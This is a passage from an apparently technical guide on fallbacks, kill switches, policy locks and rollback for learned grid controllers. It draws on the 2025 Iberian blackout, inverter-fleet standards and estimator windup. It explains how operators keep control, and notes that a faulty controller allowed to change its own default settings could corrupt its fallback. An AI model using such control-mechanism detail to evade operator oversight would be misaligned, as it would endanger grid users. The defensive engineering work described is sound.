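A static configuration always follows the same rule, but the rule's effect depends on the surrounding grid. A plant in fixed power factor mode, for example, keeps its reactive power in a constant ratio to its active power, so a solar plant that absorbs 12 Mvar while producing 40 megawatts would always absorb 0.3 Mvar per megawatt.

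For a single plant, the rule seems to handle changes in output very well, but it does not respond to the voltage itself. If clouds halve the output to 20 megawatts, absorption falls to 6 Mvar and the voltage moves from 3% to 1.5% above nominal. If the surrounding grid pushes the voltage up by 1%, a plant at fixed power factor does nothing to reduce the increase, while a plant using the volt-var curve absorbs more reactive power and limits the increase to about 0.6%.

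With many such plants on a transmission grid, the rule can make a voltage problem worse. Janusz Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that transmission lines produce a roughly constant amount of reactive power and consume more of it as their current rises. When many plants reduce their output, the lines often carry less current and consume less reactive power. The plants also absorb less reactive power, and both effects raise the voltage.

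#### Fixed power factor in the Iberian blackout

ENTSO-E's expert panel traced the blackout of 28 April 2025 to a combination of causes in conventional grid control and protection, not to an AI failure, and one of those causes was fixed power factor.

Under Spanish regulations at the time, renewable plants provided reactive power in proportion to their output, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), a summary of the panel's report. From 12:32:00, in the minute before the first large disconnection, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Their absorption of reactive power fell in proportion, which raised the voltage further. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar per megawatt, so a 500-megawatt reduction would remove about 100 Mvar of absorption.

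Southern Spain depended heavily on plants running at fixed power factor to absorb reactive power. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a simulation study, these plants were absorbing 2,300 Mvar just before the voltage rise, while connected shunt reactors absorbed 1,300 Mvar and conventional units only 74 Mvar.

Fixed power factor was one of several causes. The panel also found that several large conventional generators had often provided less reactive power than required, and that some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated. Bialek still calls the fixed mode a major contributing factor and points to Portugal, which requires inverter-based plants to help control voltage and had no voltage problems of its own before Spain's collapse brought it down. The comparison is suggestive, but the countries also differed in other ways, including their upper voltage limits, which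 ENTSO-E gives as 420 kilovolts in Portugal and 435 in Spain. Spain's higher limit left little or no margin before generators disconnected.

The panel recommends that generators control voltage dynamically wherever possible instead of keeping a fixed power factor.

#### The France–Spain link

The operators also switched the direct-current link between France and Spain from AC line emulation to fixed power. This resembles a fallback more closely, because it deliberately replaced a responsive mode with a fixed one. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, says the switch is one of the main measures in the procedure it agreed with its French counterpart for countering oscillations, and that it has been highly effective over the years. Maio lists the switch among the measures against the oscillation that began at 12:03, while an ENTSO-E statement quoted by S&P Global lists it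 among the measures against the later oscillation.

According to Maio, the operators also cut exports to France by 800 megawatts during the 12:03 oscillation and by 500 during the one that began around 12:19. They reconnected transmission lines within Spain as well. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) estimates that damping ratios rose from near zero to about 6% by 12:08 and, in the later oscillation, to about 4% by 12:21. It also finds that reconnecting 11 lines worsened the overvoltage. EPRI calls the measures relatively ineffective because its own damping estimates during the oscillations were close to zero.

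ENTSO-E attributes the higher voltage to the damping measures as a group. Power Magazine's summary names the export cuts and the reconnected lines, but not the link's switch to fixed-power mode. According to the investigators, the switch was one of several measures that together reduced oscillations and raised the voltage, but their findings don't establish how much it contributed to either effect.

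The link was still carrying its fixed power when it disconnected at 12:33:24, three seconds after the alternating-current (AC) lines to France. AC line emulation would probably have reduced the link's exports as Spain lost generation, though this is an inference, not a finding of the panel. Lower exports would have eased the power shortage, but they also reduce line loading and raise the voltage, so the outcome might have been no better.

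The grid's emergency plans had a similar weakness. They were built mainly for a shortage of generation, but this blackout began with excessive voltage. When the frequency fell, automatic load shedding disconnected customers as designed. Bialek points out that this also disconnected equipment that was absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further.

This suggests that engineers should test a learned controller's static fallback against problems other than the one that triggers it. A kill switch that moved hundreds of voltage controllers to fixed power factor at once could recreate the weakness seen in Spain, even if every plant had passed its own test.

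### Keeping the fallback valid

Operators can test fallbacks in advance with software that simulates a handover to each available one on the present grid. The software would run every few minutes, and after every major switching action, and check frequency, voltage, line loading and damping. If no fallback passes, operators should immediately reduce the grid's dependence on the adaptive controller, even if the controller is working perfectly, for example by lowering the flow on a critical line.

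Grid operators already prepare for equipment failures this way. Under the N-1 criterion, the grid must withstand the loss of any single major element, such as a line or a generator. Red Eléctrica calls this the standard basis for designing and operating power systems. Adding the adaptive controller to the list of elements makes its loss a planned contingency that the grid must withstand without operators having to improvise.

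Unlike a line, a controller can do harm without stopping, so the list of failures to test should include its worst plausible output, such as the 600-megawatt swing that would occur if the batteries suddenly charged instead of discharging. The unusual conditions after an outage are also likely to trigger the kill switch, so operators should simulate losing the controller just after each major outage as well as on an otherwise healthy grid.

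The fallback also needs spare capacity that can act in time. Some Spanish shunt reactors were out of service at the critical moment because operators had disconnected them minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage. For each device,

usable reserve = the smaller of its spare capacity and (its rate of change × the time available)

A 100-Mvar reactor that takes five minutes to connect by hand cannot help in an event that lasts 24 seconds. According to Power Magazine, the panel found in simulations that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors and real-time displays of the available margin.

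Margins can also shrink before the day begins. EPRI reports that one generator became unavailable the night before the blackout and had no replacement, and that the number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. Red Eléctrica maintains that the connected units were sufficient, including for dynamic voltage control. Both accounts come from interested parties. Bialek notes that Spain's competition and markets regulator opened a probe into the grid operator and power companies in April 2026. Either way, a fallback that relies on a particular generator needs to be rechecked as soon as that generator drops out of the schedule.

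### Lasting for weeks or months

A fallback might have to last for weeks or months, based on guidance for electric utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released this guidance, CI Fortify, on 5 May 2026. Its main assumption is that in a conflict, attackers already have some access to the networks that control physical equipment, and outside help may not be available, writes JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense in Power Magazine (2026). Operators should prepare for "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated" from other networks. They should also practise replacing systems or running them manually in case isolation fails, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

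According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, operators should plan to lose vendor support, remote monitoring and cloud-hosted tools during a cyberattack. An adaptive controller could easily be among the first systems lost. A controller that runs in a vendor's data centre would stop as soon as the connection closed. One that runs on site could stop later if it has to contact a licensing server. CISA warns that restoring systems may also depend on such servers.

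The fallback must also work without outside connections. If a conventional controller receives its settings from a cloud service every day, those settings start to go out of date when the connection closes. Staff need the network model, the software and the skill to recalculate them on site as the seasons change. Chubu's staff used to reset distribution regulators by hand only once or twice a year, but set-points for a solar plant may last only hours. Months of manual operation also require enough trained people for every shift.

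*CI Fortify* (2025), an earlier guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends that operators identify which systems a critical service needs and where to isolate them. The isolated systems should include the baseline controller, its sensors and the tools for updating its settings. The adaptive controller can be left out if the fallback is sound.

### What the reserve margin costs

Suppose a grid already holds 400 megawatts of reserve in case its largest power station fails. That reserve also covers the loss of the batteries' 300 megawatts, as long as the two losses do not coincide. If a power station failure could also make the battery controller shut down, the grid needs 700 megawatts of reserve. At $5 per megawatt per hour, the additional 300 megawatts cost $1,500 an hour, or about $13 million a year.

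A better fallback lowers this cost. If the baseline controller immediately orders 200 of the 300 megawatts, and the batteries can sustain that output until other plants take over, the additional reserve costs only $500 an hour.

This cost has to be weighed against the improvement over the baseline controller. In Shamseldein's simulation, that improvement was tiny in absolute terms. AGC alone left an average accumulated error of 0.26 megawatt-seconds in a 40-second run, equivalent to a regional grid being 6.5 kilowatts off target. The learned controller removed nearly all of that error, but generation cost about 2% more, a difference well within the variation between runs. A more realistic simulation might show a larger benefit, but these results would not justify paying for extra reserve.

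A damping controller could justify its margin more easily. Suppose the controller allows an extra 200 megawatts to flow along a corridor, and power is $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper at the sending end than at the receiving end. The extra flow saves $4,000 an hour, while 200 megawatts of reserve at the receiving end cost $1,000 an hour. The margin is then worth holding, provided operators can reduce the flow and bring in the reserve before an undamped swing grows too large.

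## Default settings for fleets of inverters and batteries

To stop a controller that manages the solar panels and batteries of 200,000 homes, an operator has to reach 200,000 devices, mostly over the residents' own internet connections. Some of those connections will be down at any moment, so a safe design cannot depend on the stop command arriving. Instead, each command from the controller expires after a set time, and a device that receives no new command returns to default settings stored in its memory.

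The evidence comes from published standards and from schemes in use, mainly in Australia. These schemes need not involve machine learning. A utility can calculate limits from forecasts and a model of its lines, and the equipment in each home follows them. A learned controller could send its commands through the same channels and would then rely on the same defaults. (The numbers in the fleet examples are invented.)

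### Why a stop command may not arrive

A command usually travels over two links, from the utility's server to a client (the software that handles messages for the home) and from the client to the inverter. The client may run in the inverter, in a separate box in the home or on a manufacturer's cloud platform.

A cloud client can confirm a command that never reached the home. According to the DER Integration API Technical Working Group's *CSIP-AUS Explainer* (2025), a guide to Australia's protocol for inverters and batteries, a client reports a cancellation as soon as it receives the request, even if it has no working connection to the site. An operator could therefore see 200,000 confirmed cancellations while thousands of inverters still follow the old command. The homes' measured output is better evidence that the inverters have stopped following it.

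Commands can also arrive slowly even when every link works. The Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group (2018) wrote the guide that California's utilities use to send commands to inverters. By default, a directly connected client checks for new commands every 10 minutes, and a separate control unit then has up to 10 more minutes to pass a command to the inverter, so a stop command could take 20 minutes to arrive.

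To stop a faulty command, the operator has to cancel it explicitly or send a new command that replaces it. Deleting it from the server is not enough. Both guides build on IEEE 2030.5, a communications standard from the engineering association IEEE. The standard's rules on *Common application functionality* forbid a device to treat a command as cancelled just because it has disappeared from the server.

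### What happens when commands stop

In IEEE 2030.5, a temporary command has a start time and a duration. When no such command is active, the device follows its default control, as set out in IEEE's *Distributed Energy Resources function set*.

When a device loses its connection to the server, the Californian and Australian guides both let it finish its scheduled commands before the default applies. Australian clients must be able to store at least 24 commands for each device, enough for two hours of five-minute commands or a full day of hour-long ones. If the server never set a default, the client then applies the fixed limit in the home's connection agreement. The protocol's text, also from the DER Integration API Technical Working Group, requires the client to keep the default settings through communication and power failures.

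If the link between the client and the inverter fails, the inverter can't use a schedule stored in the client. Under the Australian guide, the inverter should wait until the active command ends and then ramp to its default. The guide rules out an immediate jump because customers' unreliable internet connections could then cause large power swings.

The inverter needs its own timer for this. The *SunSpec DER Information Model Specification* (2024), published by the SunSpec Alliance, a trade association for solar and storage companies, defines one called a reversion timer.

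1. A controller sends the inverter a setting, such as a limit of 50% of its maximum power, and a timeout, such as 600 seconds.
2. The inverter applies the setting and starts a countdown.
3. Each new setting restarts the countdown.
4. If the countdown reaches zero, the inverter switches to an alternative setting stored in advance. This can be another power limit, a fixed power factor or a volt-var curve.

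A timeout of zero means the inverter never reverts. The specification also makes the timer optional, so a utility that relies on it should check that the inverters in its fleet have one.

A reversion timer detects when commands stop arriving, but not when a command is bad. If the adaptive controller freezes and the server keeps resending the controller's last output, the timer restarts each time and never expires. The server should therefore send a command only when the controller has produced a new one.

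#### The default for voltage control

IEEE 1547, the United States standard for connecting inverters to local grids, defines functions such as fixed power factor and volt-var control. The default is a power factor of 1, at which the inverter neither absorbs nor injects reactive power, but utilities can require another mode. In California, the utility's tariff or connection handbook specifies which functions are active at installation and their settings.

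The choice of default setting matters as much as the timer. Returning the 50-megawatt solar plant to a power factor of 1 would violate the voltage limit, but moving it gradually to the volt-var curve would keep the voltage within the limit.

California's utilities can also change the defaults remotely. A change takes effect when the device receives it and lasts indefinitely, and the protocol has no message for the device to confirm it. A faulty adaptive controller with permission to change defaults could therefore put bad values into its own fallback settings, and the operator might not notice until the devices reverted to them. The account that sends temporary commands should not be able to change the defaults.

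### What happens when commands conflict

Each command in IEEE 2030.5 belongs to a program with a priority number. When two commands conflict, the device follows the one whose program has the lower number, or the newer command if the numbers are equal. Commands conflict only if they set the same quantity, so an export limit and a power factor can apply together.

Under California's guide, local commands are expected to outrank system-wide ones. This makes sense in daily operation, because a single street may have a problem that does not affect the rest of the grid. But a faulty local command could then override a system-wide stop sent as the same type of command. An emergency stop therefore needs its own program with the highest priority.

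The end of a temporary stop can also cause trouble. Suppose a faulty command runs from noon to 4 p.m., and the operator overrides it with a one-hour stop at 1 p.m. When the stop ends at 2 p.m., a device following the 2018 version of the standard returns to its default settings, but one following the 2023 version resumes the faulty command. Australia plans to adopt the newer rule and accepts either during the transition, so some devices in a fleet might return to safe settings while others resume the faulty command. The operator can avoid this by cancelling the faulty command as well as overriding it.

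### What happens when communication returns

A client that reconnects downloads the latest schedule and follows it. After a power cut, an Australian client deletes its stored commands, applies the default and then checks for new commands. The inverter waits a minute after the power returns before generating, then increases its output gradually.

A device that receives a command late, but before its end time, carries it out for the remaining time. Devices that reconnect will therefore resume any faulty commands that are still on the server and have not expired. Operators should cancel or replace these commands before restoring the connection.

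Thousands of clients that reconnect at once can also overload the server and delay the corrected commands. The DER Integration API Technical Working Group recommends that clients contact the server at slightly different, random times. After a failed request, a client should wait a random period that grows with each attempt.

### South Australia's 1.5-kilowatt fallback

Utilities traditionally gave each solar home a fixed export limit, low enough for the worst hours of the year, which are usually on mild, sunny spring days. A flexible limit stays high most of the time and falls only when the local lines are full. SA Power Networks, which runs South Australia's local grid, reports on its trial of this approach in *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023). The limit varied between 1.5 and 10 kilowatts per phase (one of the one to three live wires that supply a home). On average, South Australian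 devices received a limit of 10 kilowatts, or their full capacity, 99.4% of the time.

If a home loses communication and does not regain it within a reasonable time, its export limit falls to 1.5 kilowatts, according to the *Dynamic Exports fact sheet* (2023) from South Australia's Department for Energy and Mining. SA Power Networks sets the same default when an installer registers a new system, or zero if it has no approval on record. The installer then briefly tests remote communication and compliance with the export limit. The 1.5-kilowatt limit does not apply throughout the state. SA Power Networks' *For Solar Retailers and Installers* describes areas where the flexible limit can fall to zero.

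The limit applies only to exports, so residents can still use their own solar power during an outage. California's devices revert in the same order, but their default depends on the tariff, the utility's handbook or a contract, so it can vary between homes.

A limit of 1.5 kilowatts is a cautious choice for the local lines, which could accept full exports more than 99% of the time during the trial. But with this limit, an outage removes much more solar power from the wider grid than necessary.

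### When a whole fleet reverts at once

Suppose 200,000 homes are each exporting 5 kilowatts when a widespread internet failure makes them all revert to 1.5 kilowatts. Each home's exports fall by 3.5 kilowatts, so the grid loses 700 megawatts. If the loss were instant, the frequency would start to fall more than twice as fast as after the loss of the 300-megawatt batteries.

Whether the homes revert together depends on how their commands expire. A command in IEEE 2030.5 ends at a fixed time of day, so it expires simultaneously in every home that has it, no matter when each home downloaded it. A SunSpec countdown starts when the inverter receives its latest setting, so inverters that received their settings at different times revert at different times.

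The Australian guide's default ramp already limits how fast each home's power can change, to 16.67% of the inverter's rated power per minute. At that rate, a 5-kilowatt inverter takes 4.2 minutes to reduce its power by 3.5 kilowatts, and the fleet loses about 167 megawatts a minute.

A random delay spreads the change further. IEEE 2030.5 lets the sender specify a maximum extra duration, and each device picks its own delay between zero and that maximum. With a maximum of ten minutes, about 20,000 homes begin to revert each minute, and the fleet never loses more than about 70 megawatts a minute. The devices do not need to communicate with each other, but the sender has to include the maximum in the original command, before the connection fails. Manufacturers also have to ensure that devices pick different random numbers, or thousands could choose the same delay.

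Operators could also stop the fleet region by region. The table compares these methods, with ten equal regions that start five minutes apart.

| Method | Time until all homes have reverted | Steepest loss of power | Works without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reversion | None | 700 MW at once | Yes |
| Default ramp | 4.2 minutes | 167 MW per minute | Yes |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes, then ramp | 14.2 minutes | 70 MW per minute | Yes |
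| One region every 5 minutes, each with the ramp | 49 minutes | 17 MW per minute | Only if each region's commands have a different end time |

Power plants that can add 3 megawatts per second (180 per minute) could only just keep up with the default ramp but could easily keep up with the random delay. As with any ramp, the grid still needs the full 700 megawatts in reserve.

Regional stops let operators check the effect on one region before they continue, and they are the best choice when communication works and the fault is not urgent. However, one region loses 70 megawatts while its neighbours lose nothing, which can shift the flow on the lines between them. Random delays instead spread the loss across the whole fleet.

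When an operator cancels an active command that includes a random delay, the standard requires each device to delay the cancellation too. This protects the grid from a sudden change, but a harmful command can keep running in some homes for up to ten more minutes. A resident can stop it immediately by overriding it at the device.

#### What local control can add

Droop control can offset some of the lost power while the fleet reverts. With 5% droop on a 50-hertz grid, a frequency dip of 0.1 hertz makes each 5-kilowatt inverter add 200 watts, or 40 megawatts across the fleet. That replaces only a small part of the 700 megawatts, but it arrives within seconds. Homes that have just reduced their exports can usually supply it from unused solar power, if the rules let frequency support exceed the export limit.

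Local voltage control could reduce the change in output when inverters revert to their default settings. With a volt-watt curve, an inverter reduces its power only when the voltage at its own connection is high. If the default combined such a curve with a higher export limit, homes on lightly loaded streets could keep exporting. But a transformer can overload while the voltage is still normal, so some streets would still need a low fixed limit.

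Switching the devices off completely is a poor substitute for either. The Australian protocol's de-energise command stops managed devices from generating or consuming power. If an operator sent it to reduce a surplus of solar power, it would also stop the batteries that were absorbing part of that surplus, which the guide warns can make the original problem worse. A separate command disconnects the devices electrically, which the guide suggests for cases such as a cyberattack.

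### How long a command should last

A short expiry time causes needless reversions. Suppose each device checks for a new command every five minutes, and 1% of these checks fail at random. A five-minute command would then expire without a replacement about three times a day in each home. A 15-minute command would expire only after three failures in a row, or about once in ten years. Real failures are less independent, since a fault at one internet provider can cut off thousands of homes for hours.

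A long expiry time prolongs the harm if the last command was wrong. Suppose a faulty controller lets each home export 5 kilowatts when the local lines can carry only 1.5 per home, and 10% of the fleet is offline and misses the operator's cancellation. Those 20,000 homes export 70 megawatts too much until their commands expire. That is 17.5 megawatt-hours of excess after 15 minutes and 140 after two hours. An overloaded line or transformer may overheat well before then.

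For a battery, the expiry time may give no protection. A 5-kilowatt battery that stores 10 kilowatt-hours can discharge at full power for only two hours, so a three-hour command to do so will empty it before the command expires.

Stored schedules extend the risk, because an offline device follows every command it has already downloaded. If a faulty controller sends 24 hourly commands, the device may follow bad commands until the schedule ends a day later, even though each command expires after an hour.

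The DER Integration API Technical Working Group recommends that future schedules taper towards the default, because an internet outage might coincide with an unexpected change in the weather and leave the utility unable to correct the limits. In the example, the schedule could lower the export limit from 5 to 1.5 kilowatts in seven hourly steps of half a kilowatt. An offline fleet would then lose 100 megawatts each hour instead of 700 all at once when the schedule ends. The taper also reduces the harm from a faulty command that sets the limit too high, provided that something other than the faulty controller applies the taper.

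The expiry time can also depend on what the command does. A command that raises exports above the default can overload local equipment, so it should expire quickly. A command that lowers exports can usually last longer, because locally it mainly wastes solar power. But if it covers the whole fleet, it should expire sooner, because the grid may run short of power.

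## Locking the policy while control continues

The measures so far take control away from the adaptive controller. Operators may instead want to keep it running but stop it from changing, for example when its output looks sound but they distrust last night's update. A policy lock does this. The evidence comes from control theory, simulations of small systems and general software practice, and some of the simulations have nothing to do with power. (The solar plant's numbers are invented, as before.)

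### Three locks

A learning freeze stops training from changing the policy's weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The controller keeps everything it learned before the freeze, including the most recent update.

A version pin restricts the controller to one version of the policy, which engineers have tested and approved. It blocks any other version, whether from an automatic update, a technician's mistake or an intruder. If the policy has been learning since its approval, going back to the approved version discards what it learned. The controller's output may then jump, so this step needs a bumpless transfer like any other handover.

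An action range limits the commands a policy can issue, whatever it learns. At the solar plant, where the midday voltage would be 6% above nominal without reactive power control, requiring the plant to absorb 5 to 15 Mvar keeps the voltage between 2.25% and 4.75% above nominal, inside the 5% limit. At night, when the plant exports nothing, the same range would make it absorb at least 5 Mvar needlessly and pull the voltage 1.25% below nominal. The range therefore has to change with the plant's output, and a separate program has to enforce it so that a bad update could not widen it.

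Only the action range protects against a flaw already in the approved version. The policy can still swing between the two ends of the range, so engineers also need to limit how fast the output can change.

### What to freeze besides the weights

A policy can change even if its weights are frozen. Suppose the software subtracts the average voltage from each reading and divides the result by the standard deviation before passing it to the network. With an average 2% above nominal and a standard deviation of 1%, a reading 5% above nominal becomes 3. Suppose the software then recalculates these values after a week of higher and more variable voltages, and the average rises to 3% above nominal and the standard deviation to 2%. The same reading now becomes 1, so the network responds to a dangerous voltage as if it were ordinary.

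| Item | During a learning freeze | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output scaling | Freeze | New scaling changes the policy as much as new weights do |
| Exploration noise (random variations that let a learner try new actions) | Switch off | It disturbs the grid and serves no purpose without learning |
| Internal memory of recent measurements | Keep running and record | With frozen memory, the controller would respond to old conditions |
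| Integrators | Keep running and record | They remove lasting errors, and a restart needs their values |
| The learning rule's own state | Freeze and save a copy | Learning could otherwise resume with a jolt |

The learning rule's state includes the stored training samples, the step sizes, and any measure of how uncertain the learner is. Control theorists have studied that uncertainty measure for decades because changes in it during a quiet night can cause a failure the next morning.

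### How quiet periods prepare a failure

Suppose the solar plant's controller continually estimates θ, the fall in voltage for each Mvar absorbed, whose true value is 0.25%. A standard method for this is recursive least squares. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, give its general form, which for a single parameter reduces to

P_new = P / (λ + φ²P)

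θ_new = θ + P_new × φ × (y − φθ)

Here φ is the latest change in absorption, y is the fall in voltage that followed, and P measures the uncertainty of the estimate. With several parameters, P is a matrix. The forgetting factor λ makes older data count for less, so the estimate can follow a changing grid. Engineers usually choose a value between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error.

If λ is 0.99 and absorption changes by 1 Mvar at every sample, up or down, P settles at 0.01. Each sample then corrects the estimate by 1% of the prediction error. On a calm night absorption stays constant, so φ is zero and the samples contain no information about θ. The estimate does not change, but the rule still divides P by 0.99 at every sample. After 500 samples, P has grown by a factor of 1/0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 152, to 1.52. This takes 33 minutes at one sample every four seconds.

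The controller then absorbs one more Mvar just as a nearby capacitor bank switches on and raises the voltage by 0.5%. The predicted change was a fall of 0.25%, but the measured change is a rise of 0.25%, an error of 0.5%. With P at 1.52, this error moves the estimate from 0.25 to about −0.05, whereas with P at 0.01 the estimate would have fallen only to 0.245. The new estimate has the wrong sign and implies that absorbing reactive power raises the voltage, so the controller will respond to high voltage by absorbing less.

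*A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) calls the problem "estimator windup", and it resembles the wind-up of an integrator on standby. Slower forgetting postpones it, so at a forgetting factor of 0.9999 the same growth takes more than two days. A factor of 1 prevents it, but Hovd and Bitmead explain in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift* that the estimator then eventually turns itself off and cannot follow even slow changes.

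#### Drift and bursting

A learner with several parameters can also go wrong gradually. To tell the parameters apart, it needs persistent excitation, meaning that the signals vary enough in every stretch of time. A single sine wave, for example, is enough to identify only two parameters.

Hovd and Bitmead simulate a system whose two parameters, a and b, both equal 0.7. The input is constant, so the data determine only the ratio b/(1 + a), which is about 0.41. For example, a = 1 and b = 0.82 would fit equally well. The estimates quickly reach a pair with the right ratio, and measurement noise then moves them from one such pair to another.

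This drift is harmless until the estimates imply that the controller has almost no influence over the equipment. The controller then makes violent corrections, which engineers call bursting. The burst provides informative data, so the estimates improve, and the drift starts again. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several well-known estimation methods can behave this way.

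Operators may get no warning that the learner's parameter estimates are drifting. In a second simulation by Hovd and Bitmead, which covered about two million samples, only four of five unknown parameters could be identified from the signal. The estimates drifted, yet the controller performed similarly to a version without drift. Goel and colleagues prove that, for data without noise, prediction errors shrink to zero whether or not the excitation is persistent. Accurate predictions during a quiet month are therefore poor evidence that the learner is working properly.

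The theory gives a good reason to freeze learning in quiet periods. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) write that the slow instability of adaptation is "not observed in feedback systems with fixed parameters". It is less clear how far the theory applies to neural networks. Many of them learn in small gradient steps and have no matrix P, so the factor of 152 does not apply to them. They might still drift, since the simple gradient method that Hovd and Bitmead analyse also drifts.

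#### Remedies

The table applies several remedies to the solar plant's bad half hour.

| Remedy | Estimate after the disturbance (true value 0.25) | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | |
| Learning pause, which freezes θ and P while absorption is constant | 0.245 | Needs a reliable test of whether data are informative |
| Upper limit of 0.05 on P | 0.226 | Slower learning after a real change |
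| Bounds of 0.1 and 0.4 on θ | 0.1 | Engineers must know the plausible range in advance |

A dead zone stops the updates while the predictions are close to the measurements. This reduces drift, because small noise can no longer move the estimates, but makes the model slightly less accurate. It would not have helped the solar plant, where the 0.5% error was far larger than any sensible dead zone.

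A learning pause or freeze has to stop changes to P as well as to the estimate θ. If the software stops updating θ but keeps dividing P by 0.99, P grows, and the first update after unlocking will be the largest.

Another remedy, leakage, constantly pulls the parameters towards reference values. This prevents drift but biases the estimates, because the reference values are rarely exactly right. Hovd and Bitmead apply the pull only to combinations of parameters that the data contain no information about. Goel and colleagues instead restrict forgetting to the combinations that new data provide information about.

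### Bad and outdated policies

Locking a policy preserves any flaws it already has. A frozen controller would repeat the rare dangerous actions seen in the 2022 microgrid study whenever the grid returned to the same states, so it still needs a baseline controller and a condition for switching to it.

A good policy also becomes outdated as owners add solar plants, retire generators and rebuild lines. In the microgrid study, Damare and colleagues took a controller trained with solar panels and a diesel generator and tested it with solar panels alone. Its average error was 2.4 times larger than in the setting it was trained for. The reverse test produced a 4.7-fold increase, so policies with more varied training seem to become outdated more slowly. Shamseldein's simulated controller held up much worse, failing nearly all its safety checks at higher inertia.

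### Continuous learning or reviewed updates

Supporters of continuous learning can point out that the most useful data come from the states that the equipment actually visits. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues trained a neural network to steer a simulated rover to a target among obstacles. A baseline controller took over whenever the network proposed an action that would take the rover out of the recoverable region, and the network retrained while the baseline was driving. The baseline took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 retraining updates.

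The researchers then tested each version of the network without the baseline, from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Retraining updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that reached the target | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates. But the results in the table also support reviewing updates before using them. After 20,000 updates, the network was safer than the original but timed out more often and had a lower average score. A controller that learns continuously would have used this version in service, but a reviewer could have waited for a better one. An offline test would also have exposed the retrained version of Shamseldein's controller that the safety checks almost always rejected.

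The best interval between reviewed updates depends on how fast the policy ages and what each review costs. Suppose each release costs c, including the expected harm from a bad version that passes the tests, and the daily loss from an ageing policy grows by g every day. With an update every T days, the average daily cost is

c/T + gT/2

which is lowest at T = √(2c/g). If a release costs $20,000 and the daily loss grows by $100 a day, the best interval is 20 days. If the grid changes four times as fast, it is 10 days.

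This calculation assumes gradual ageing. Monthly updates are too slow to respond to a line outage, so operators need an approved policy for each likely network layout, or a baseline controller that can manage all of them. For most grid functions, reviewed updates seem the better choice, because a copy of the policy can train continuously on live data while the pinned version controls the equipment until engineers approve a successor.

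### Signed versions and rollback

A version pin works only if the software can recognise the approved version. When engineers approve a policy, they combine its weights, scaling, action range, program code and settings into one package and add a digital signature, which is a code calculated from the package with a secret key. The controller checks the signature before loading the package, and the check fails if anything in the package has changed. A valid signature shows that the package is the one the engineers approved, but they may still have been wrong to approve it.

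Rollback restores an earlier approved package as a whole, because restoring only the old weights could combine them with new scaling and create an untested policy. Before the old version takes over, its internal memory needs to be filled with recent measurements, and its integrators need to start near the live output. Keeping the packages on site allows a rollback while outside connections are closed.

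An old package still has a valid signature after engineers discover a flaw in it, so an intruder or a hurried operator could reinstall it. The controller therefore needs a list of withdrawn versions as well as a way to check signatures. Logging the version number with every command lets investigators find out which policy was in control.

In North America, NERC's reliability standard CIP-010 already requires something similar for software in general. It applies to control systems whose failure or misuse could have a medium or high impact on the grid. Version 4 requires owners to keep a record of what should be installed on these systems, called a baseline configuration (unrelated to a baseline controller). The record lists the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source applications, custom software, open network ports and security patches.

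Owners must authorise and document changes to this configuration, update the record within 30 days, and check that a change has not weakened security controls. They must also verify the source and integrity of new software where the supplier provides a way to do so. Additional rules for high-impact systems cover testing changes beforehand and checking for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. The standard also covers vulnerability assessments and temporarily connected devices, such as laptops and memory sticks.

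Model weights do not appear by name in that list. If an owner treats them as part of the custom software, a controller that learns every four seconds would make 21,600 changes a day, far more than anyone could authorise. If the owner treats them as data, the policy could change completely without any change to the official record. Pinned versions avoid both problems because each new package can be authorised and documented as a single change.

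### Learning while the baseline controller is in charge

When the baseline controller takes over, the learner can stop learning or use the time to correct the mistake that caused the switch. Phan and colleagues freeze the network's weights while it controls the equipment and update them only while the baseline is in charge.

The learner can retrain on the baseline's actions. It records what the baseline did and what happened next, then scores the result. These data come from the real system, so no simulator is needed.

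The alternative is to retrain the network in shadow mode. The software simulates each of the network's proposals for one time step and scores the predicted result. This gives the network direct feedback on its own behaviour, but the feedback is only as accurate as the simulation.

Phan and colleagues chose shadow mode because a network that imitates the baseline may lose the performance that made it worth using. Damare and colleagues tried both shadow mode and retraining on the baseline's actions in their microgrid, and found "comparable benefits". They prefer retraining on the baseline's actions because it uses fewer resources. Their network learns from the score of each action, so it does not simply imitate the baseline.

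Whatever the retraining method, the bad action should probably stay in the training data. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum and tested each on 1,000 runs. When training replaced every unrecoverable action with the baseline's action, the networks proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. They proposed none when training kept those actions and penalised them heavily. This experiment covered initial training, not retraining after a switch. But Damare and colleagues also add the penalised action to the training data in both of their methods, which may help explain why the two perform equally well.

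Each network started retraining from the rare states in which it had proposed dangerous actions, and the droop controller was in charge while it retrained. Control returned to the network once the microgrid seemed likely to stay recoverable for a set number of control periods. The retrained networks still failed in some of those states when that number was two, but in none when it was three or four. Retraining was very fast. In the solar-only microgrid, with the number set to three, it took 88 control periods in total, or 0.28 seconds.

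These results show only that retraining corrected known mistakes, because the researchers tested the networks on the same states they had used for retraining. Other dangerous states may remain. Nobody can review a new policy in a fraction of a second, so on a real grid the retrained version should stay in shadow mode until engineers approve it.

### How interruptions can bias learning

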